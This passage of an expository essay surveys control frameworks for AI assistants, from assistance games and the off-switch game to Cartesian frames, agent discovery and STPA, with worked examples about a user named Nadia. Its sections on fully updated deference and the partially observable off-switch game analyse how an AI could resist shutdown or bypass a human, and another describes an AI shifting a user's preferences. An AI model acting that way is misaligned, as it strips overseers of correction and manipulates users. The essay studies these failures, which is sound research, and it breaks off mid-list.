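Random assignment makes it unlikely that the shift only reflects who chooses to confide in an AI. The groups differed at the start, but the personal and free-choice groups still shifted more after the analysis adjusted for those differences. The larger weakness is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained after dropouts and exclusions. Shi and colleagues also relied on stated preferences, so they do not know whether people later confided in AI more and in their friends less.

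The analysis of the conversations is harder to interpret. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. The validation may have changed their preference, but people already drawn to AI may also have shared more problems and so received more validation.

Even a large study may measure only one direction of the feedback loop between people and AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) randomised AI feedback across 34,340 scientific manuscripts and measured whether authors revised their papers and later adopted AI tools. These outcomes capture the AI's influence on authors but not their influence on the AI. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes a more general trade-off between methods. Randomised trials usually last only weeks, field studies can follow real use for longer but do not support causal claims, and simulated users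 drift as conversations get longer.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, since they have the users and the long-term records. Such experiments will be more important for personal agents, which these trials did not cover. An agent that acts for its user changes the data it learns from. If Nadia's assistant keeps cancelling her restaurant bookings to save money, her bank records will contain few restaurant payments, and the assistant may conclude that she doesn't enjoy eating out. A company could measure this effect by letting a random half of its agents learn from such records and giving the other half a fixed profile, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their survey group.

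## Frameworks in which the AI does not know the human's goal

An agent that concludes from Nadia's bank records that she dislikes restaurants is guessing at her goal. Classical control does not involve such guesses, because somebody outside the loop supplies the reference. In an assistance game, the AI's objective is to get the person what she wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats whatever she says or does as evidence. Nadia's request to save £300 a month is then a measurement of what she wants instead of a reference. It is strong evidence that she wants savings, but weak evidence that she would skip the rent to get them.

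### Two players with one reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, on the assumption that she pursues it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in building an assistant this way. A robot that adopts the reward function of somebody who wants coffee will want coffee itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is. They therefore defined a game between a human and a robot, with these parts:

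- A set of states s, and actions aᴴ and aᴿ for the human and the robot.
- Probabilities for the next state, given the current state and both actions.
- A parameter θ that describes what the human wants. It stays fixed, and only the human knows it.
- A reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive.
- A prior, known to both, that gives the probability of each starting state and each θ.

Because the players share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although no term in the equations rewards either.

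In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she were working alone, her best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if she makes two paperclips with the robot watching, it infers only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that takes this as a sign that she values them about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

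The robot learns by Bayes' rule. Its new belief in each θ is proportional to its old belief times the probability that someone with that θ would have acted as the person did. Suppose Nadia's assistant thinks she is equally likely to be vegetarian or to eat anything, and she picks bean stew over chicken. A vegetarian would always pick the stew, and someone with no preference would pick it half the time, so the probability that she is vegetarian rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The assistant remains uncertain because someone who eats anything might also pick the stew. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this limit an inference ceiling. It arises whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another, however rational the person is. The paper also gives conditions under which the person and the robot can find an optimal way to cooperate by accounting for how the other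 reasons.

### The reduction, and what is new

Games in which two players hold private information are usually much harder to solve than problems with one decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule saying what to do for each possible θ. The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from her action.

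This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole state. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so 1,000 world states and 10 possible goals give 10,000 hidden states. The players can act optimally using only s and the robot's current belief about θ, without remembering the rest of the history. The problem is still hard because, with 3 human actions and 10 goals, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ (59,049) rules at each step.

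Much of an assistance game is ordinary control under uncertainty. Stochastic control already estimates hidden states, and the human's goal, θ, can be one more component of the state. Control engineers also know that a controller may need to probe a system to learn about it. Assistance games differ in two ways. First, the designer in stochastic control knows which results are good and is unsure only what state the system is in, while the robot in an assistance game can know the physical state exactly and still not know whether it is good. Second, the robot learns about the goal from a person who wants it to understand her. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had a hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment, so it could not represent her reasons to teach.

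The optimal solution assumes that the players have agreed on their strategies beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who must learn to coordinate over T rounds. The paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Quadrupling the number of rounds cuts the shortfall per round by about 30%, or by half if the players share a code from the start. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee requires the human to run a learning algorithm too, which Nadia will not do.

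### The off-switch game

If a robot can learn nothing more about θ, its uncertainty makes no difference, because it maximises the average reward over the possible goals. An off switch can change this by letting the human give the robot information. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot chooses between acting at once, switching itself off, and proposing the action to a human, who can allow it or switch the robot off.

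Suppose Nadia's assistant is considering a move of her savings that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Nadia knows whether the move is good and decides wrongly with probability e, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

| Nadia's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Best choice |
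|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0 | 4.16 | Defer |
| 40% | 2.8 | 0 | 2.32 | Act |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | Act |

The assistant defers to Nadia as long as she is wrong less than about 35% of the time. Its only objective is her good, so it assigns no penalty to being switched off in itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain whether the action is good defers only to a human who never errs, and even then gains nothing. High confidence has nearly the same effect. If the assistant believes the move is good with probability 0.95, it overrides Nadia once her error rate exceeds about 4%.

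That can be the right response. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also considered a more reliable human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot must again be uncertain to keep the switch, though the 40% row shows that uncertainty is not sufficient.

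Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant with no idea what the person wants doesn't know which action to propose. In the paper's calculations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### A wrong prior and full updating

The AI's incentive to defer depends on its own beliefs, which may themselves need correcting. Suppose a programming error makes the assistant 99% sure that the move is good, when the evidence supports only 60%. If Nadia errs 20% of the time, the assistant values deferring to her at 7.90 and acting at 9.82, so it acts. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience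 depends on getting less right, for example one small verified module instead of an entire prior. The bank's limit on Nadia's transfers is a safeguard of this kind.

Another objection applies even if the AI starts out very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the assistant could disable the switch, study Nadia's past decisions until it knew whether the move was good, and only then act, it would expect 6, compared with 4.16 from deferring to Nadia if she errs 20% of the time.

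*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns this into a general argument:

1. An AI defers because people's behaviour carries information about its true goal.
2. If so, the AI can also learn the goal by observing people, and it will eventually have learned all it can.
3. It then averages over whatever uncertainty remains and behaves as if it had a fixed goal, so it has no further reason to defer.
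4. A capable AI can foresee this and may resist shutdown now in order to pursue the goal later.

Making human behaviour uninformative doesn't help, because the AI then has no reason to defer in the first place.

The obvious reply to the updated deference objection is that an AI that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. The Alignment Forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach* argues that researchers give the objection too much weight, though it allows that the approach may have other problems that can't be solved. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained in a comment on the post why the objection matters to people who expect the prior to be wrong. They hoped that corrigibility would remove the need to specify a procedure that learns the right values given unlimited data, but uncertainty alone does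 not remove it.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it will listen to people about that, but no evidence can persuade it that they don't want paperclips. Full updating is therefore dangerous mainly when the prior is wrong, because the AI then stops deferring once it is confident in the wrong goal, whereas an AI with a sound prior and a sound model of human behaviour stops when it no longer needs to defer.

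Some researchers try to make the robot obey a stop command regardless of what the command reveals about the human's goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the assistance game, and actions that let the robot block or cause its own shutdown. The robot should do neither, and the value of an emergency stop should not depend on the task. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good adds up to another, so no amount of task reward could outweigh a stop command. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different approach, proposed by Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. Under both approaches, the designer must still build in obedience correctly, a problem the off-switch game was meant to avoid.

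### When the AI knows something the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. In their main example, an assistant has code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

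| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asking only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible in this game.

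The assistant bypasses her for her own benefit, but she cannot check this from what she sees. If the assistant told her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and raise the average to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the human does not, or if it can communicate everything it observes.

Partial improvements in information or communication do not reliably make the AI defer more. Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often in optimal play. Adding a limited communication channel can have the same effect, because it makes new joint strategies possible and the best of these may involve less deference. Extra information or communication never lowers the expected payoff in optimal play, so a designer who added either and checked only performance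 would miss the drop in deference. Real assistants usually know many things their users don't, and they cannot include them all in a report short enough to read.

### Preferences that the AI can change

In an assistance game, the human's goal θ is fixed. When Nadia decides to spend her savings in Lisbon, the assistant has to interpret this as new evidence about what she wanted all along. The model cannot represent a change in her goal, or an assistant that caused one.

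*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* removes the restriction. Its dynamic reward Markov decision process has states s, actions a, a set of possible θ and a reward function R_θ for each, and it moves according to

probability of (next s, next θ), given (s, θ, a)

θ stands for everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. An ordinary decision problem has one standard for the best policy. Here each θ may favour a different policy, and the equations do not settle which θ should count.

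In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and scores the first round −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each round +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten rounds are worth −1,000 by his original standards, 800 by the standards he has in each round (−100 + 9 × 100), and 1,000 by the standards he ends with.

Carroll and his co-authors compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

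| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends with | Ignores her earlier objections completely |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can lock them in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward influence |
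| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May forbid almost everything |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

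Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can be unsafe, even though the AI seems to gain nothing by altering them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, it will keep him one, even if he begins to lose interest on his own. The same objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

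Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not remove the problem either. An AI that looks one step ahead would leave the original Bob alone, because converting him lowers the reward by 100 at the first step. But it would choose clickbait, which gives reward immediately and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead stops the AI from choosing clickbait but makes converting Bob worthwhile from the third step. For a simple class of cases under real-time reward, the paper proves that if influence permanently raises the average reward, it always becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

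ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight objectives, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable θ. From the accepted policies, it picks one for which no alternative scores higher under one θ without scoring lower under another. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the condition for acceptance, but that condition would also rule out many useful services. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons that a child resents and later loves, most people would want the AI to go ahead, yet the numbers could be the same, so no formula based only on them can distinguish the two cases.

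The paper assumes that the designer knows every θ and how it changes, so better inference would not solve the problem. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of whose preferences count. Later theory has made progress on changing preferences, but much less on the assistant's influence over them. The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues holds when Nadia's preferences differ from round to round, if the sequence is fixed before the game begins. They also proved that learning is fundamentally limited when her preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do if the assistant influences her.

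### From ten goals to language models

Earlier methods could solve assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant that cannot see the plan helps a person build a house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to choose what to do.

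With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and cut the person's actions by four. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced blocks, so it was treating the correction as evidence about the plan. In another version, the team rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

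Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train language models this way. The actions are messages, θ is a written description of a task, one model plays the user, and another judges whether the task is done. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user as long as the judge could tell. But the judge then supplies the reference, so when it misjudges whether a task is done, the assistant is trained toward the wrong goal.

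*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to existing language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

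Suppose Nadia's request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1. If the action is final, acting on the more likely meaning is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If she can correct a mistake afterwards, acting on the more likely meaning is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so the assistant should act without asking.

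In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, it was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings and apparently spent the extra effort polishing their answers. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and language models simulated all the users.

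Assistants are increasingly trained with simulated users, and the choice of reward raises the problem of influence again. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants learned from whole conversations with a simulated user. Those rewarded with the simulated user's own ratings satisfied users better than those scored by a separate judge, and took much less computation to train. Their objective was the average rating over the conversation, which is close to the real-time reward that favours converting Bob. Tests with a simulated user whose intent stays fixed cannot show whether an assistant has learned to change people's minds. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that such work mostly uses language models to play the user, and describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of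 simulator affects the assistant's ability to work with people.

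## Frameworks without a fixed controller and controlled system

In an assistance game, the AI does not know the goal, but the designer still decides in advance which player is the human, which is the AI and what passes between them. Some frameworks do not fix these roles in advance. They derive the roles from the mathematics or from experiments, or let one person or machine hold several at once.

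### Systems as sets of trajectories

The control theorist Jan Willems objected to describing every system as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, defines a system as a triple

Σ = (T, W, B)

T is the set of times and W is the set of values the variables can take. B, the *behaviour*, is the set of trajectories over time that the system's laws permit. A model in this sense is an exclusion law, because it only specifies which trajectories are possible.

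When two systems are connected, the only possible outcomes are those that both permit. For example, an 80-ohm resistor obeys Ohm's law, V = 80I, which permits 8 volts with 0.1 amps but not with 0.2 amps. The law does not make either voltage or current the cause of the other, and an engineer can fix either one and let the other follow. If the resistor is connected to a battery whose voltage drops as it supplies more current, V = 9 − 10I, the only pair that satisfies both laws is 0.1 amps and 8 volts, and neither component sets it alone. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (2019) writes this kind of connection as the intersection of the two systems' sets of permitted outcomes.

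Willems thought the usual diagrams, in which the output of one box feeds the input of the next, misdescribe most physical connections. When a pipe joins two water tanks, the pressures at the join become equal, and water flows out of one tank at the same rate as it flows into the other. If an engineer models each tank with pressures as inputs and flows as outputs, the pipe connects input to input and output to output. His lecture *Open and Connected* lists price and demand among the pairs of variables that systems share in this way.

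Control also looks different. A door-closer is a spring and a damper attached to a door. If the door has mass m₁, the closer has mass m₂, θ is the opening angle and F is the push of somebody's hand, the two together obey

(m₁ + m₂)θ″ + dθ′ + kθ = F

The designer chooses the damping d and the stiffness k so that the door shuts quickly without banging. The closer has no sensor and no measurement noise. Describing it as a feedback controller would mean treating it as a device that measures the door's angle and differentiates the measurement twice, which engineers avoid because it amplifies noise. In Willems's terms, the closer controls the door by removing the trajectories in which the door bangs or stays open. The bank's limit on Nadia's transfers controls her assistant in the same way.

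### A dialogue as a behaviour

The behaviour of a dialogue is the set of transcripts that can occur. Suppose Nadia and her assistant exchange messages for three rounds, and each message is either cautious or keen about spending. Nadia writes n(t) and the assistant replies with a(t). Each copies the other's tone:

assistant: a(t) = n(t)

Nadia: n(t+1) = a(t)

Of the 2⁶ = 64 conceivable transcripts, 8 satisfy the assistant's law and 16 satisfy Nadia's. Only two satisfy both, one cautious throughout and the other keen throughout.

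Willems defines controllability without mentioning a state. A system is controllable if, for any two permitted trajectories, some permitted trajectory follows the first up to now and, after a delay, follows the second. Over a longer conversation, each party alone is controllable, because each changes tone as soon as the other does. Once they are talking to each other, the pair is not controllable, because no permitted transcript goes from cautious to keen. That shift requires something else, such as a friend's advice or a change to the assistant. Testing either party alone would not show that the pair is uncontrollable.

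One advantage of the approach is that neither party has to be treated as a disturbance to the other. Another is that interconnection restricts the trajectories a system already has and creates no new ones, according to *Behavioural Approach to Distributed Control of Interconnected Systems* (2021). If the assistant's behaviour, across every possible user and every possible reply from the outside world, includes no transfer above £300, then connecting it to another system is guaranteed not to produce one. However, the whole behaviour is difficult to know, because tests reveal only some of its trajectories.

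However, Willems's approach changes less for a chatbot than it first appears to. Willems accepted that the division into inputs and outputs is natural, and often necessary, in information processing. A dialogue is information processing, and the assistant's reply cannot change the message it answers. *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021) adds that the approach keeps inputs and outputs but derives them. A division into inputs and outputs always exists in linear systems with a finite-dimensional state and laws that do not change over time.

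Behavioural theory is also least developed for systems that are random and nonlinear, as language models are. Because a language model samples its words, almost any transcript is possible, so a list of possible transcripts is little use without probabilities. *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* (2022) extends the theory to random systems, but only linear ones. *Mathematical models for geometric control theory* (2013) reported no known substantial behavioural work on nonlinear systems. *Trajectory Manifolds for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the approach to nonlinear control but assumes that sensors measure the full state. People may also want to impose qualitative rules on a dialogue, such as that each warning should make the assistant less willing to encourage a purchase. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026), which studies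 how responses fade when a stimulus repeats, calls it an open question whether behavioural tools can handle such rules.

The two surviving transcripts also don't show who sets the tone, because the same two would survive if the assistant wrote first in each round and Nadia copied it. An analyst who wants to know what Nadia or the assistant could have changed needs a description that includes their choices.

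### Dividing one world in several ways

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, keep the division between an agent and its environment but treat it as one of many ways to divide the same world. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple

C = (A, E, ·)

The set A contains the agent's options, and the set E contains the environment's. The operation · combines an option a in A with an option e in E to give a world a·e in W, so a small frame can be written as a table with a row for each a, a column for each e, and the world a·e in each cell.

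In the earlier example of Nadia's £250 coat, she had £1,300 in her current account and £1,100 in rent due. Here, her assistant can also move £100 from her savings. The cells show the resulting balance.

| | Nadia buys the coat | Nadia doesn't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant moves £100 | £1,150 | £1,400 |
| The assistant does nothing | £1,050 | £1,300 |

A talk with the same title, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines what an agent can do about a property S, meaning a set of worlds:

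- The agent can **ensure** S if some option a puts a·e in S for every e.
- The agent can **prevent** S if some option a keeps a·e out of S for every e.
- The agent **controls** S if it can do both.

The same four worlds can be arranged in different tables, depending on who the agent is. When the assistant is the agent, the rows are its options. Swapping the rows and columns makes Nadia the agent. Treating the two as a single agent gives a table with four rows and one column, and treating a bystander who can only watch as the agent gives a table with one row and four columns.

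| Property | The assistant | Nadia | Both as one agent | A bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 moves | Ensure and prevent | Neither | Ensure and prevent | Neither |
| Nadia buys the coat | Neither | Ensure and prevent | Ensure and prevent | Neither |
| The rent is covered | Ensure only | Ensure only | Ensure and prevent | Neither |

Nadia and the assistant can each guarantee that the rent is paid, but neither can cause a shortfall alone. If the rent goes unpaid, each could have prevented the shortfall, but neither controlled it by Garrabrant's definition. An analyst using a model with one controller and one disturbance would have blamed whichever party they had labelled the controller.

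Information adds options to the table. If the assistant learns about the coat before acting, it can also move the money only if she buys the coat, or only if she doesn't. The first rule leaves £1,150 or £1,300, so the assistant can now guarantee that money moves exactly when it is needed for the rent. In general, an agent can *observe* S if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first in worlds inside S and the second in worlds outside S.

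Garrabrant proved that if there is at least one possible environment, no agent both observes and controls the same property. An agent that did could adopt the contradictory rule "move the money if and only if I don't move it". The theorem doesn't rule out a thermostat, even though it measures the temperature it controls, because a world in this framework can be a whole history. The temperature at noon, which the thermostat observes, and the temperature at one o'clock, which it influences, are then different properties.

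Under this strict definition of control, the assistant controls nothing if the bank might freeze every account, with the same result whatever the assistant does. The assistant can't prevent any property that holds under the freeze, and it can't ensure any property that doesn't. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a meteor that might strike before the agent is born, and handles it by stating what the agent controls if there is no meteor.

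Frames can also represent agents of different strengths. A morphism from one frame to another consists of two functions. The function g turns each option of the first agent into an option of the second, and h turns each environment of the second frame into an environment of the first, so that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

where ⋆ is the second frame's operation. If a morphism exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first. One exists, for example, if the assistant keeps its old options and gains the power to move £200. Garrabrant and his co-authors use related tools to describe a sales department inside a corporation, or a person before and after a binding commitment. The committed person has fewer options and counts as a subagent of her earlier self.

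This flexibility addresses part of the problem of embedded agency, because the analyst no longer has to find the one correct boundary between agent and environment. But the framework does not predict what the agent will do. It assumes that the agent chooses freely, and the table does not show whether that is true. For example, an analyst could swap the rows and columns of a table of umbrellas and weather and treat the rain as the agent. Garrabrant's later work on finite factored sets, which he explains in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), models how events depend on one another without taking belief or agency as a basic notion.

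### Finding the agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, so the rain would not count as an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability

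0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left wins it with probability 0.3. The experimenter now makes the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches its intended square only a quarter of the time. The two probabilities swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts going left is an agent. One that always goes right because of a limp isn't, even though its choice was the best one before the change.

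To separate the goal from the means, the experimenter can also break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for instance by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm makes such comparisons across all the variables. It labels a variable a decision if the rule that sets it adapts for the sake of later effects, and a goal if the agent adapts for the sake of that variable itself.

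The same test can settle whether the assistant is steering Nadia's spending in the conversation where it copies her tone. Researchers could change the setup so that enthusiastic replies make her spend less, and give the assistant a chance to learn this. If the assistant then changes its tone, it had been choosing that tone for its effect on her spending. If it keeps copying her, it influences her spending without steering it.

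The test does not always agree with the labels used in control theory. A thermostat is the standard example of a controller, but it fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. It passes if the system under test includes its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy no longer adapts once training stops, so the agent is the training process. A language model that changes its behaviour when a prompt describes the new situation would pass without retraining.

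The test has cast doubt on a safety argument. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that the recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the model of the user comes from. If developers train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and therefore what the recommender shows. The recommender then adapts to its own influence on people, which is the sign of goal-directed influence.

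They also proved that the algorithm finds the right agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. In plain terms:

- Agents respond optimally to every intervention.
- They never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
- Only decisions adapt in the way the test looks for.
- Researchers can impose any deterministic rule on any variable.
- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to one agent.

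People and language models don't always respond optimally, so the test provides evidence about them, not proof. An assistance game breaks the last assumption because Nadia and her assistant share a single reward, which leads the algorithm to wrongly count them as one agent. The algorithm's result also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out whether the rent is paid, the bank balance may look like the assistant's final goal.

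*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm can find an agent in one causal model but not in an essentially identical one, just because the modeller wrote the decision rules as separate variables in only one of them. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. A graded measure seems to suit AI systems better, since they may adapt to some changes and ignore others.

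### Setting and getting goals

A causal test needs variables that researchers can measure and change, which they rarely have for a court, a profession or a country. Chin and colleagues use a broad definition of control that covers such cases: setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, each with its own kind of failure.

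| Requirement | How it fails | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | People cannot agree on goals, choose unattainable ones or cannot change them | Recommender systems that radicalise users of social media |
| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Readings are biased or late, decisions stall, or action comes at the wrong time | Biased facial recognition in policing |
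| Requisite variety | Disturbances are too many, too fast or too varied for the available responses | Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence |
| Sufficient alignment among goals | Parts of an organisation work against its aims or each other, or their goals drift apart | An Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy |

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, whereas much writing on AI risk assumes that an AI gains the control people lose. For example, suppose a court can examine 100 exhibits a week and receives 80. If image generators add 60 fakes a week, the backlog grows by 40 exhibits a week, and the court can no longer achieve its goal of deciding cases on sound evidence. The generators have not gained control of the court, since they have no goal for it and no power over its verdicts.

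Cartesian frames support the logical part of this claim. Adding possible environments to a frame can reduce but never increase what the agent can ensure or prevent, as the frozen bank accounts did to Nadia's assistant. No other agent has to gain the power this agent loses. How much control people have lost this way is a separate, empirical question.

Watson and Brezovec take a more radical position. Drawing on the sociology of Niklas Luhmann, they argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, so controlling one is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that their own definition of control covers the methods these critics recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions. That reply is convincing if the methods reliably produce the results someone wanted, but the critics doubt that they do in politics and public debate.

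Chin and colleagues' definition is broad and leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so it can't settle a disagreement about whether a court with a 10% backlog is in control. Under this definition, a person can also stay in control by giving up her more ambitious goals. Chin and colleagues respond by specifying who is in control and at what level, which at least makes the disagreement explicit. For example, a court may have lost control of its timetable but not of its verdicts.

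Broad accounts can also leave readers unsure what to do. The forum post *Controlling AGI Risk* proposes that every element of society's systems of people and technology is a possible place to control the risk from AI. One commenter summarized the post as "Someone will have to do something" and asked what that something was.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, turns this kind of broad view into a procedure. It describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people, teams, programs or AI agents. The same party can be the controller on one link and the controlled system on another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

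1. List the losses that the people involved want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing each command and the feedback that comes back.
3. For each command, work out how it could become unsafe.
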